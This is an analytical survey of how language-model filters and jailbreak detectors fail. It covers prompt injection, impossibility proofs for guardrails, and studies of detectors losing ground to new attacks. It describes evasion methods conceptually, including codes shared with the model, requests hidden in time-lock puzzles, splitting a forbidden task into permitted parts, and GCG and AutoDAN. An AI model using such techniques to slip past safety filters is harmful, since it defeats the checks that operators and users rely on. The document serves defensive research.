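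In computer security, a "confused deputy" is a program with special privileges that an outsider can trick into using them on the outsider's behalf. A clerk with the key to a records room would be one if they fetched any file named on a slip of paper without asking who wrote it. The usual fix is to check that whoever makes a request has the authority to make it. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because developers can't build such a check into it with certainty. They can make an attack less likely and limit the damage, but if they can't accept the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

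A model trained to predict the next token can still learn to ignore instructions in a CV. But because no boundary separates instructions from data, this behaviour is a tendency acquired in training, like a refusal, and some unfamiliar text may overcome it. David C reasonably concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy, as SQL injection does, though models could still become very hard to fool.

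The argument does not apply to jailbreaks. If engineers built a model that kept data and instructions perfectly separate, the hidden line in the CV would have no effect, but a jailbreak would still count as a genuine instruction from the user. Parameterised queries have the same limitation. They stop a stranger from rewriting a command, but they don't stop an employee with access to the customer database from looking up a former partner's address.

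David C was writing about prompt injection and didn't need to make this distinction, but a reader who took the post as an account of jailbreaks would expect too much from a better architecture. If the model could always tell the developer's text from the user's, some jailbreaks would fail, such as those that imitate a message from the developer. The user could still make the forbidden request without posing as someone else.

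### What ordinary validation can still do

A developer who doesn't need a general-purpose assistant can restore some of the conditions for validation by restricting what the system accepts. The strictest option is a menu. Glukhov and colleagues describe an email assistant that accepts only approved templates, such as a request to forward a message from one named person to another. A classifier picks the template closest to what the user typed, and the system stores the names separately. The developer can inspect every template in advance. If the approved prompts are fixed and the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the developer can replace the model with a table of prepared answers. An unusual sentence in a chat is very weak evidence of tampering, but MDN notes that on an ordinary web form, a choice that was never on the menu is strong evidence of it.

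A system that accepts only requests matching a template would reject most harmless ones. A library's chatbot with forty templates could renew a book, but it couldn't help a reader who remembers only that the book had a blue cover and was narrated by a dog.

Length limits are easier to apply. A 300-character limit leaves enough room for questions about opening hours and blocks attacks that depend on a long text. But it also prevents customers from pasting in a contract for review, and many harmful requests fit into one line.

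Converting characters to a standard form still helps, because a filter has fewer spellings of each word to handle. For checking text, SEI often favours a Unicode form called NFKC, which replaces many variant characters with ordinary ones. This can destroy information by turning x² into x2, for example, which matters in a mathematics tutor. The developer also has to pass the converted text to the model, or the filter and the model will process different inputs.

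Validation is most useful where a model's output is structured. An agent that makes payments has to give the payment program an amount and a payee, and ordinary code can check these as it would a date. MDN recommends JSON Schema, a standard for describing valid JSON data, for this kind of check. A bank could reject any payment over €100 or to a payee the customer hasn't approved, whatever had persuaded the model to attempt it. This would also block legitimate payments to new payees, so the customer would have to pay a new plumber some other way. A payment within the limits can still be unwanted, and for an email tool the code can check the address but not the meaning of the message.

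David C recommends putting more effort into code that restricts what the system can do than into keeping malicious text away from the model. One rule, which David C credits to an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. An assistant reading a stranger's email would therefore lose access to the tools its owner can use. David C also advises logging failed attempts to use a tool, because an attacker will probably need several tries and the early ones may reveal the attack.

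Glukhov and colleagues work out a stricter version, based on access controls that long predate language models:

1. The designer gives every user, model, tool and file a level of trust.
2. A tool carries out instructions only from users and models at its own level or higher.
3. A model may take in data only from sources at its own level or higher.

Under these rules, a model that can forward the owner's email may not read a stranger's message. A second, less trusted model has to read it, and that model can't use the forwarding tool. To get useful information back to the owner, the designer can let the second model fill in an approved template, such as one reporting that a named sender wants a meeting on a certain date. The templates block almost all injected instructions, but they also block almost anything else the designer didn't foresee, such as a tactful apology. Glukhov and colleagues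 add the templates because they accept that the access rules alone would be too restrictive for much practical use.

Restrictions on tools do little when the harm lies in the answer itself, as when someone asks a chatbot for dangerous instructions. In these cases a developer can sometimes get the missing context from outside the prompt, by finding out who the user is. Anthropic allows businesses that build on Claude to change some of its default behaviour. For example, a service that has confirmed medical supervision can let Claude give dietary advice beyond the usual safety limits. A hospital could check its nurses' credentials once and then permit detailed questions about doses. However, this check would still let in a nurse with bad intentions, and it would exclude the parent who has the same question.

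## What impossibility proofs say about filters, and what they leave open

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have asked whether a filter could be perfect, and they have proved that several kinds cannot be. Each proof depends on assumptions about the filter, the model or the attacker. Some of these assumptions fit real chatbots well, but others hold only for systems that nobody would build.

### Programs that contradict their detector

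The oldest of these proofs, from *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984), concerns computer viruses, which are programs that copy themselves into other programs. Suppose a detector $D$ could read any program and always answer correctly whether it is a virus. An attacker could then write a program that runs $D$ on itself and infects other programs if and only if $D$ answers "not a virus". $D$ would be wrong about this program whichever answer it gave, so a perfect detector can't exist.

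*On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) reaches the same conclusion from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Evans takes an arbitrary program $P$, redirects its file changes to temporary copies so that $P$ itself can't infect anything, and adds an infection step at the end. The combined program behaves like a virus only if $P$ stops. A perfect virus detector would therefore solve the halting problem.

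The argument also works if the last step deletes files or steals passwords. Rice's theorem, from 1951, generalises it to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Every such property is undecidable, which means that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program has the property.

Glukhov and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to language models, which read and write code. If a company forbids code that behaves like malware, it is judging programs by their behaviour, and the theorem implies that no filter can enforce such a rule exactly. Using a language model as the filter doesn't help, because a language model is also a program.

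Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not technically apply to real computers. A machine with finite memory either stops or returns to an earlier state and then repeats itself forever. Evans notes that one could, in principle, simulate any program until one of these happens. But a memory of just 300 bits has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ possible states, so this approach is not practical for a filter.

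A more practical reply is that the proof guarantees only that each detector will misclassify some program. Cohen observed that someone can write a detector for any particular virus, and a virus that evades any particular detector. Cohen suggested tolerating some false positives and false negatives to catch most viruses, but warned that an attacker who knew the detector's threshold could stay within it.

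Rice's theorem also has little bearing on many ordinary jailbreaks. Instructions for making a poison are dangerous because of what they contain, and a reader can recognize the danger without determining whether a program halts.

### A code that only the user knows

Glukhov and colleagues have a second result that holds even if every output has a maximum length. It has three premises:

- The model can re-encode its answer in whatever way the user asks.
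- A forbidden answer remains forbidden after re-encoding if the user can decode it.
- The filter sees only the output and doesn't know which codes the user knows.

They conclude that the set of permitted outputs must contain either every string or none.

For example, imagine a chatbot in a pirate game that can produce only four outputs. It may talk about the weather, but it must not reveal where the treasure is. A player privately arranges a code with the model that swaps the two topics:

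| Output | Plain meaning | Meaning in the player's code |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny | The weather is sunny | The treasure is in the north |
| Rainy | The weather is rainy | The treasure is in the south |
| North | The treasure is in the north | The weather is sunny |
| South | The treasure is in the south | The weather is rainy |

The filter can't distinguish a "Sunny" that describes the weather from a "Sunny" that reveals the treasure is in the north. The player may know the code, so by the second premise the filter has to forbid "Sunny". It has to forbid "Rainy" for the same reason, which leaves no permitted answer. A similar swap is possible whenever a policy permits at least one string and forbids at least one other, so the only possible policies are to permit everything or to permit nothing.

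The weakest point of this argument is the assumption that every possible secret meaning is a real one. Most players who read "Sunny" want to know about the weather, and a filter that is allowed a few mistakes can let the word through.

The third premise often fails too. The model usually learns the code from the prompt, which an exchange classifier also reads. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their result doesn't cover a filter that combines inputs and outputs, but they point out that a user can describe the code as a complicated program, and that checking what such a program does brings back the undecidability problem.

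The user also needs a code that can convey text they don't already have. The player knew both possible answers in advance and needed only to find out which was true. But someone who wants a long set of instructions can't use a code that pairs those instructions with a harmless poem, because writing the code would require having the instructions already. General methods such as encryption don't have this problem, but ordinary encrypted text looks like noise. A filter could block anything that looks like noise, though this would also block some legitimate technical work. To get past such a filter, the hidden message would have to look like normal prose.

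### Forbidden wholes from permitted parts

A user can also divide a forbidden task into permitted ones, which Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt. Their example is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to restore them. Its individual functions can be harmless, since backup software also reads and encrypts files. A user could request each function in a separate conversation, receive only acceptable answers, and then assemble the program.

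The forbidden text is $w = S(e_1, \ldots, e_n)$, where the $e_i$ are permitted parts and $S$ is the structure that joins them. The filter receives each part separately but does not receive $S$. Glukhov and colleagues note that Isaac Asimov described a similar loophole in fiction, where several robots that are not allowed to harm people each perform a seemingly innocent step in a poisoning.

In the extreme case, the filter permits only two outputs, such as "yes" and "no". A user who can get the model to convert a forbidden text into bits could still extract it one bit at a time. The argument assumes an extremely capable model and a weak check on prompts. At 8 bits per character, extracting a page of 2,000 characters would also take 16,000 answers, which would give the operator many chances to notice.

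Mosaic prompts are more worrying when the parts are large, but the user still has to know how to combine them. A model that will output any letter of the alphabet hasn't revealed a secret document, because only someone who already has the document knows how to arrange the letters. Mosaic prompts therefore help experts more than the non-expert weapon builder Anthropic's team had in mind when it designed its classifiers. However, the model might also explain how to combine the parts, which would help non-experts too.

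The other premise is that the filter evaluates each answer separately. A detector that groups similar requests from different accounts, like the one Brown and colleagues built, can recover some of the missing context. But it has no access to information that a user already knows or gets from another company's model.

### Puzzles that a fast filter can't solve

The proofs in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) rely on the fact that a filter normally uses less compute than the model it protects. An attacker can hide a request behind a calculation that the model has time to complete and the filter doesn't.

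The calculation is a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device from 1996 for sending a message that nobody can read until they have done a set amount of work. One algorithm quickly produces a puzzle from a solution $s$ and a difficulty $t$, and another recovers $s$ from the puzzle in roughly $t$ steps. The puzzle is secure if nobody with much less time, even with many processors in parallel, can do noticeably better than chance at guessing which of two solutions it hides.

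The original design uses repeated squaring. The puzzle is a pair of numbers $n$ and $r$, where $n$ is the product of two secret primes, and the solution is

$$s = r^{2^t} \bmod n.$$

If $n = 77$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, someone who knows only these numbers has to start with 2 and square ten times, keeping the remainder after division by 77 each time. This gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The person who made the puzzle knows that $77 = 7 \times 11$, so they can calculate $(7-1)(11-1) = 60$, find that $2^{10} = 1024$ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and get $2^4 = 16$ directly. Anyone can factor 77, but nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to factor the product of two very large primes. Cryptographers also believe, but haven't proved, that anyone without the factors has to do the squarings one after another.

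Ball and colleagues' Theorem 1 concerns filters on prompts. Let $G$ be any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. Then there are an adversarial source $G'$, about as fast as $G$, and a model $M'$ such that:

- prompts from $G'$ can make $M'$ produce harmful outputs, and
- if time-lock puzzles exist, no filter that runs significantly faster than $M'$ can distinguish prompts from $G'$ from prompts from $G$.

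A language model uses random numbers to choose its words. In the proof, $G'$ replaces these numbers with a puzzle and an encrypted request, which together look random, so the resulting text reads like an innocent prompt. Simple encryption would not make the request look like normal prose. The proof constructs $M'$ to recover the numbers from the text, solve the puzzle and decrypt the request. The filter does not have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it cannot distinguish the text from an ordinary prompt.

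The theorem proves that such a model exists, not that every model is vulnerable in this way. $M'$ behaves almost exactly like an ordinary model on innocent prompts, but it also searches every prompt for a hidden puzzle and compares what it decrypts with a predetermined set of harmful requests. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have caused real losses. They cite the 2016 theft of over $60 million through a flaw in programs on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, which experts had considered a theoretical edge case. The example is a good reason to take odd constructions seriously, but it isn't evidence that ordinary training produces a model like $M'$. The theorem is a more direct warning to a customer or regulator who hopes to make someone else's untrusted model safe by putting a filter in front of it.

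A company could avoid the speed premise by using a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that the company might then use the filter in place of the model, and that someone would have to make sure the filter itself was safe. This is a fair point about cost, but a company can run two copies of one model, using one to answer and the other only to judge. This would have caught some of the unsafe answers from some of the models that Uppaal and colleagues tested.

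The theorem also assumes that the filter can't inspect the model's internals. If $M'$ decrypts a harmful request, the decrypted request has to appear somewhere in its calculations, where an activation probe might detect it. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come only from filters outside the model, and that intelligence can't be separated from judgment. Their proof supports the first claim for filters that must work with every possible model, while the second is a broader philosophical interpretation of the proof.

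The results are stronger if the model cooperates with the attacker. Ball and colleagues prove that when the two share a secret key, or the attacker uses the model's public key, a filter that can't break the encryption fails even if it has more time than the model. These results don't need time-lock puzzles, only more basic cryptographic assumptions.

### Harm that nobody can recognise in time

Theorem 4 implies that a filter can't always detect harmful content by reading the model's output, even though the content has to appear there. For every sufficiently varied model $M$, there are a model $M'$ and a standard of harm $\mathcal{H}'$ such that $\mathcal{H}'$ rates the outputs of $M'$ as harmful. If time-lock puzzles exist, no efficient filter can distinguish these outputs from those of $M$, even if it runs for longer than the model.

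The proof reuses the same technique. $M'$ hides a puzzle in its output, and whether $\mathcal{H}'$ counts the output as harmful depends on what the puzzle contains. Since $\mathcal{H}'$ represents the output's effect on the world and isn't a program, the proof can make the puzzle exponentially hard.

This standard of harm doesn't fit most jailbreaks. Someone who asks for dangerous instructions needs to be able to read them, so instructions locked in a puzzle that would take centuries to solve are useless to them. The user could solve an easier puzzle, but so could a filter with as much time and the same knowledge. Ball and colleagues point out that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Theorem 4 is more relevant to outputs whose consequences are hard to foresee. Their example is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company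 exclude certain clients.

A real model might not be able to produce these outputs. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) proves that a system that generates tokens in order, with only a small private memory, can't perform many standard cryptographic tasks, including producing fresh public-key encryptions. To perform them, it would need a large memory or an external tool. This is less of an obstacle for agents, because many of them can run code.

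### When an exact guard exists

The virus proof and Glukhov and colleagues' application of Rice's theorem both concern particular policies. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) give a condition that covers any policy on outputs. They define a policy as a set $B$ of forbidden strings, and a guard as a program that reads a prompt and an output and blocks or passes the output. A sound guard blocks every forbidden output, a permissive guard passes every permitted one, and an exact guard does both. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a guard that blocks everything is sound.

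Their main theorem assumes that the model can produce every finite string. An exact guard then exists if and only if $B$ is decidable, that is, if some program can determine for every string whether it belongs to $B$.

One direction holds because a program that decides $B$ can serve as the guard. For the other direction, suppose an exact guard exists. To decide whether a string $w$ is forbidden, we can search through all prompts and random choices until we find a combination that makes the model output $w$. The search always ends because every string is a possible output. We then run the guard on that prompt and $w$, and its result shows whether $w$ is forbidden.

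If the policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, a programmer could correct them with a lookup table and get an exact guard. A sound guard, which never allows a forbidden string, must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones.

Some useful policies are decidable, such as blocking any response that contains one of a fixed set of secrets. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a filter that does this and reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence in the test eventually failed. But a re-encoded secret could pass the filter.

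Policies about behaviour are harder. Amer and colleagues prove that no guard can exactly enforce a rule against programs that ever perform a harmful action, if the model can output every program. A monitor of a running program can enforce the corresponding rule exactly if it sees every action and can stop each one in time. A bank's limit on an agent's payments works this way. But if the harm lies in the text a reader receives, the monitor has the same problem as the guard.

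Amer and colleagues extend their result to messages that lead a reader to do harm, but only for an imaginary reader who carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They caution that it is "not a theorem about persuasion". They also take the set of forbidden strings as given, so their result doesn't address cases like the question about painkiller doses.

The main theorem assumes that output length is unlimited, but real models have a maximum. With a limit, the set of forbidden outputs is finite, and a table of them would be an exact guard. Building that table would require classifying every possible output, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of only 100 tokens, there are more than $10^{500}$ of them. Amer and colleagues also prove that for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can produce the right guard for every length limit. So the theorem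 doesn't rule out an exact guard for a real model, but the length limit doesn't provide a practical way to build one. A particular system might still have a guard that is easy to run.

None of these theorems gives a minimum for a filter's average error. A filter can be wrong on infinitely many strings and still have a low average error if those strings are rare. Amer and colleagues illustrate this with a guard that passes only the permitted members of a large finite collection of outputs. The guard never passes a forbidden output, and if the collection covers 99.9% of normal use, it blocks a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. Such a guard exists even for an undecidable policy, but no algorithm can build one from every possible collection, so people would have to supply the correct verdicts in some other way.

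In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) adapts a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel to argue for the stronger conclusion that adversarial prompts will evade any set of guardrails, including those of models with a finite context window. But the unprovable statement in the proof is that every algorithm that outputs a given prompt is longer than some number. This is a fact about the prompt's complexity, not its harmfulness. A filter could fail to prove it and still recognise the prompt as an attack, so the proof doesn't establish the conclusion about jailbreaks. Vassilev also recommends that defenders search for new adversarial prompts and update their rules to cover them, and this advice doesn't depend on the proof.

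### Rewriting prompts without a jump

A filter can also rewrite a suspicious prompt instead of blocking it. Ball and colleagues prove that this kind of filter has limits too. Their proof uses watermarks, which are hidden patterns that identify a model's text. If a watermark can survive a certain kind of editing, an attacker can use the same technique to hide a request that survives a filter making that kind of edit.

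Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, use geometry instead of cryptography. They give every prompt $x$ a score $f(x)$ for how far the model's response departs from safe behaviour, and call the prompt safe if the score is below a threshold $\tau$. A wrapper $D$ rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. They consider three properties:

- $D$ is continuous, so similar prompts have similar rewrites.
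- $D$ preserves utility, which means that it leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- $D$ is complete, which means that after rewriting every prompt is safe.

They prove that no wrapper has all three properties if the score is continuous, both safe and unsafe prompts exist, and the space of prompts is connected (all in one piece).

In the simplest case, the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each prompt's score is the number itself, and the threshold is 0.5. The wrapper must leave safe prompts such as 0.4, 0.49 and 0.499 unchanged. Since it is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged. But 0.5 is not below the threshold, so the wrapper isn't complete.

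A computer proof checker has verified the theorem. The failure may still be harmless, because the theorem guarantees only a prompt exactly on the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues point out that nothing bad happens if the model's response there is a polite refusal. They also prove a stronger theorem in which a whole region remains unsafe, but it applies only if the score rises too steeply beyond the threshold for the wrapper to compensate.

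The stronger theorem was tested on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, using a grid of 82 measured points that represented different kinds of prompt. One test used a wrapper that did nothing, so the prediction that unsafe points would stay unsafe was bound to succeed. A more informative test used a smooth wrapper that moved points across the grid. The theorem predicted that 3 points would remain unsafe, and all 3 did, as did 65 others it made no prediction about. This is consistent with the theorem, but the wrapper didn't rewrite actual prompts.

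Most filters avoid the trilemma because they aren't continuous. On the line, a wrapper can leave everything below 0.5 unchanged and send everything else to 0. This wrapper is complete and preserves utility, but it jumps at 0.5. A filter that blocks prompts makes the same kind of jump, since changing one word can turn an answer into a refusal. Bhatt and colleagues explicitly exclude blocklists, separate classifiers, output filters and safety training from their result.

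Text is also made of separate tokens, so there is no prompt halfway between two neighbouring ones. For a finite set of prompts, Bhatt and colleagues prove that a complete wrapper that preserves utility must give at least two different prompts the same rewrite. They treat this as a loss of information, and note that any system for recording attacks has to see the original prompts. But a filter meant to replace many different attacks with one refusal is supposed to lose that information.

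### An error rate instead of "never"

Some of the proofs show that a system cannot both stay useful and never violate a policy based on meaning or behaviour. Even where the proofs don't apply, nobody can confirm that a filter will never fail by testing a finite number of prompts. A demand for a model that nobody can ever jailbreak, like the one the US has made, therefore gives a developer nothing to measure until the first failure, and the simplest way to be sure of meeting it is to block everything.

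Blocking more isn't necessarily safer. Amer and colleagues argue that a cautious filter may withhold a warning, a remedy or the information needed to notice that the policy itself is wrong. Their theorem means that for an undecidable policy, someone has to choose which mistakes to accept, but it doesn't establish that any particular filter withholds this kind of information.

They recommend that a policy state a tolerated error rate, the expected pattern of use, the adversary it assumes, and who will review the cases that the system gets wrong. The adversary matters because a low average error can conceal a serious weakness. Let $\alpha$ be the share of uses that come from attackers, $\sigma$ the probability that an attacker obtains a forbidden output, and $\lambda$ the minimum loss when this happens. If no loss is negative, the expected loss per use is at least

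$$\alpha\,\sigma\,\lambda.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, 5% of these attacks succeed, and each success does at least €200,000 of damage. The expected loss is then at least €1 per use. If the filter makes no other mistakes, it is right 99.9995% of the time. If the attackers then find a method that always works, the filter is still right 99.99% of the time, but the expected loss rises to at least €20 per use.

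A better requirement would specify what the attackers know, how many attempts they get and whether they can see which prompts the filter blocks. It would set a maximum success rate for those attackers and a maximum false positive rate for everyone else. Testers could check whether a system meets it, and customers could compare systems. The result would apply only to attackers like those in the test, so someone with more time or a new method might succeed more often.

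Not stating a filter's error rate doesn't reduce it, even if any stated rate seems too high, as it does for help with a biological weapon. If a developer could accept only a rate lower than any test can demonstrate, it has a reason not to rely on a filter, and perhaps not to offer that capability at all.

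## Why detectors learn attacks after they appear

There is a simple argument for expecting detectors to lag behind attackers:

1. A developer builds a detector from examples, and the detector learns what those examples have in common.
2. Attackers can find out what the detector blocks, and they choose their next attack accordingly.
3. No feature of the text is common to all jailbreaks, so the next attack need not resemble the examples.
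4. The detector will therefore miss new kinds of attack until someone finds them, labels them and adds them to its training data.

The third premise is easy to accept, because a role-play story, a request in cipher and a string of optimised gibberish can have the same purpose but look almost nothing alike.

Piet and colleagues compare jailbreak detectors with antivirus software, which stops known attacks and, its makers hope, some new ones. Traditional antivirus software relies on signatures, which are sequences of bytes found in a virus but not in harmless files. The company obtains a copy of a new virus, picks out a signature and sends it to customers' computers, which have no protection against that virus until the update arrives.

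The comparison with antivirus software is imperfect in two ways. A trained classifier can flag a prompt that only resembles its examples, whereas a signature matches an exact sequence. But an antivirus program that is updated late can still find and delete a virus on the disk, while a chatbot's operator can't take back an answer that someone has already read.

### What the examples have in common

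The examples used to train a detector can share features that have nothing to do with attacks. Researchers often collect jailbreaks from one source and harmless prompts from another, so a detector can score well by learning to tell the two sources apart.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the effect in activation probes, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. In the usual test, a probe trains on part of every dataset and then classifies the rest. A probe on the model Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.996 on this test, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Fomin then left one whole dataset out of the training at a time and tested the probe on that dataset, and the score fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

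Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts, so a probe could classify their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. The datasets were easy to tell apart, as a separate classifier identified the correct one 96.6% of the time.

To find the shortcuts, Fomin compared the weight $w_j$ that a detector gives to feature $j$ with the weight $w_j^{(-i)}$ it gives to the same feature when dataset $i$ is missing from the training, and took the lowest ratio:

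$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A value near 1 means the feature matters about equally whichever dataset is left out. If the value is far below 1, or negative, the feature is useful only because of one dataset. Email formatting is an example, since one of the harmless datasets consists of company emails. Depending on the language model, between 28% and 44% of the most important features were shortcuts of this kind. Fomin tried several standard corrections, such as giving some training examples more weight, but none closed the gap.

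A test of publicly available guard models found the same pattern. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) gave ten models 1,445 prompts, most of them from published collections and 145 newly written for the study. All ten did worse on the new prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, fell from 91.0% accuracy on the published prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The smallest drop, for one of IBM's models, was 6.5 points.

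Young suspects that some guard models had trained on the published prompts. That is plausible, but many of the new prompts were disguised as ordinary business or research requests, which may be harder to recognise however old they are. Fomin's experiment avoids this problem because it tested the probes on the same prompts both times and changed only the training data. However, a dataset left out of training may differ from the others in style, type of attack or both, and the drop in score doesn't show which difference caused it.

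### Ten months of real jailbreaks

Neither experiment follows attacks over time, but Piet and colleagues did, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They measured distribution shift, a change over time in the inputs a detector receives. In their formal description, the probability $p(x)$ of receiving a prompt $x$ can change, and so can the proportion of jailbreaks, but $p(y \mid x)$, the probability that a given prompt has the label $y$, stays fixed. For example, a jailbreak from March is still a jailbreak in November, though people may be using others by then.

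The harmless prompts came from a public collection of conversations with chatbots, in which the researchers found and relabelled 54 hidden jailbreaks. About 900 of the other jailbreaks came from internet forums. The remaining 3,000 came from JailbreakChat, the website where people voted on exploits, and their dates are partly simulated. For each day, the researchers drew ten exploits from archived copies of the site. Half the time, on average, they favoured exploits with the most votes, to imitate novices who use well-known exploits. Otherwise they favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate people who follow trends. They then gave each exploit its own harmful request.

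A detector trained only on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. That is a large relative increase, and it could mean many missed jailbreaks on a popular service. But the detector still caught about 19 out of 20, and it would have missed far more if every new exploit had been unlike the old ones.

Two things made the task easier than it would be in practice. The 3,000 jailbreaks from JailbreakChat contain only 76 different exploits, so many exploits appeared repeatedly with different requests attached. The researchers also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or try to evade it. The jailbreaks were posted in 2023, before a university built the detector, so the people who posted them weren't responding to it. The 5.5% therefore reflects changing fashions and new ideas, and does not test the second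 premise of the argument.

### Retraining on its own labels

One remedy is to have people label each week's prompts and retrain the detector on them. Labelling is expensive, so Piet and colleagues tried a cheaper method called self-training. Each week the detector labelled the new prompts, and the researchers treated those labels as correct and trained the next version on everything collected so far. Averaged over the whole period, the share of missed jailbreaks fell from about 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and retraining with correct labels did no better.

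It may seem odd that a detector can improve by studying its own guesses. Suppose that every exploit has three features, and that a detector flags any exploit with at least two features it has learned to associate with jailbreaks. It starts with one example, which has features a, b and c:

| Week | New exploit | Fixed detector | Self-trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b, c, d | Caught | Caught, and learns d |
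| 2 | c, d, e | Missed | Caught, and learns e |
| 3 | d, e, f | Missed | Caught, and learns f |
| 4 | x, y, z | Missed | Missed, and learns x, y and z as harmless |

By week 3 the exploit has nothing in common with the original example, but the self-trained detector has adapted to each change along the way. In week 4 the detector fails on a new exploit, and retraining makes the failure worse because that exploit enters the training data with the wrong label.

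Self-training therefore needs enough initial human labels and frequent retraining. When Piet and colleagues gave the detector one week of human labels instead of a month, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.3%, compared with 99.8% for a detector retrained on correct labels. When they also retrained it only every two months, it caught 95.5%, the same as a detector that they never retrained. To save money, they also tried retraining only on the half of the prompts that the detector classified with the least confidence, but this didn't improve detection. With a month of initial labels and a false positive rate of 1%, that version caught 97.8%, slightly less than the 98.0% it would have caught without retraining.

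An attacker who knew about self-training might also try to mislead the detector, for instance by sending prompts that teach it to treat a planned exploit as harmless. The researchers found no sign that the detector was corrupting its own training data, but their data included no attempts to make it do so.

### Judging an exploit by its effect

Since no feature of the text marks every jailbreak, Piet and colleagues also built a monitor that looks for a common effect. Their method, which they call active monitoring, tests directly whether an exploit is universal:

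1. A language model answers the suspicious prompt, and a separate classifier checks whether the response is harmful. If it isn't, the monitor goes no further.
2. Another language model separates the exploit from the request it carries. It did this correctly 95% of the time.
3. The monitor combines the exploit with ten other harmful requests, each for a different kind of harm, and collects the responses. The researchers had chosen requests that the test model normally refuses.
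4. If the responses contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor reports a jailbreak.

A long prompt may lead the model to ignore the substituted request and keep answering the original one. All ten responses would then be harmful, but in the same way. Because the monitor counts the kinds of harm rather than the harmful responses, it would not wrongly count the exploit as universal.

At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful response. (The paper's introduction misprints this figure as the share detected.) The self-trained detector missed 0.2% on the same data, so active monitoring is the weaker method for familiar attacks.

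The order reverses for unfamiliar attacks. The researchers created prompts with GCG and AutoDAN, two programs that search for text that makes a model comply. Neither kind of attack appears in the 2023 data. These are the results for prompts that produced a harmful response:

| Attack | Caught by active monitoring | Caught by the self-trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 79% | 14% |
| AutoDAN | 51% | 10% |

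The clearest evidence for the known-pattern argument comes from a detector that caught nearly every jailbreak of a familiar type but missed about nine out of ten of an unfamiliar type, even though the attackers hadn't designed the new attacks to evade it.

Active monitoring can miss a jailbreak written for a single purpose, because it relies on the exploit working with many requests. The step that separates the exploit from the request also often failed when part of the prompt was nonsense. The monitor acts only after a model has produced a harmful response, and it then has to generate ten more responses. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to bring possible new attacks to human analysts, who could add them to the detector's training data. This could fill a gap in that data, since the monitor recognised 75% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful response and that the self-trained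 detector had missed.

Other detectors learn what ordinary traffic looks like, or train on written rules about forbidden content, so they don't need examples of attacks. The argument only partly applies to them, because its first premise is about detectors that learn from attacks.

### Learning from a single example

Once someone finds a new attack, a developer may need very little else to block it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers should stop hoping for a defence that resists every attack and concentrate on blocking each new type of jailbreak soon after it appears. They tested six published attack strategies on three language models, each protected by a filter that checks the prompt. They gave the defences as few as one successful example of each strategy.

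One example is too little to train on, so another language model summarised the strategy behind it and wrote imitations aimed at other harmful requests, 1,000 for each strategy. The best defence retrained the filter on these imitations together with harmless prompts. It cut the success rate of new attacks by 99.6% when they used the same strategy as the example, and by 93.6% when they used an altered version of it, such as a different code or added misspellings. It refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. In a test that combined both kinds of attack, the success rate was 12% without the imitations and about 1.3% with all 1,000.

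In another defence, which resembles an antivirus signature, a language model wrote text patterns to match the examples. After one example per strategy, these patterns reduced the success of further attacks of the same kind more than fifteenfold. They were much less effective than the retrained filter against altered versions. This shows the advantage a classifier has over a signature in recognising attacks that resemble earlier ones.

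The altered attacks were all variants of six strategies for which the filter already had examples, and Peng and colleagues never tested it on a new strategy. They also chose the variants in advance, whereas a real attacker could keep trying until one worked. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew how the defence worked might design an attack to evade it.

These experiments suggest that the known-pattern argument is right about new families of attack but too strong about variants of known ones. Piet and colleagues' fixed detector still recognised most jailbreaks after nine months, and Peng and colleagues' filter stopped most altered attacks after one example of the original. The results for GCG and AutoDAN show that detectors do less well on new families. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (October 2026) still described generalisation to new strategies as an important challenge for deployed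 systems.

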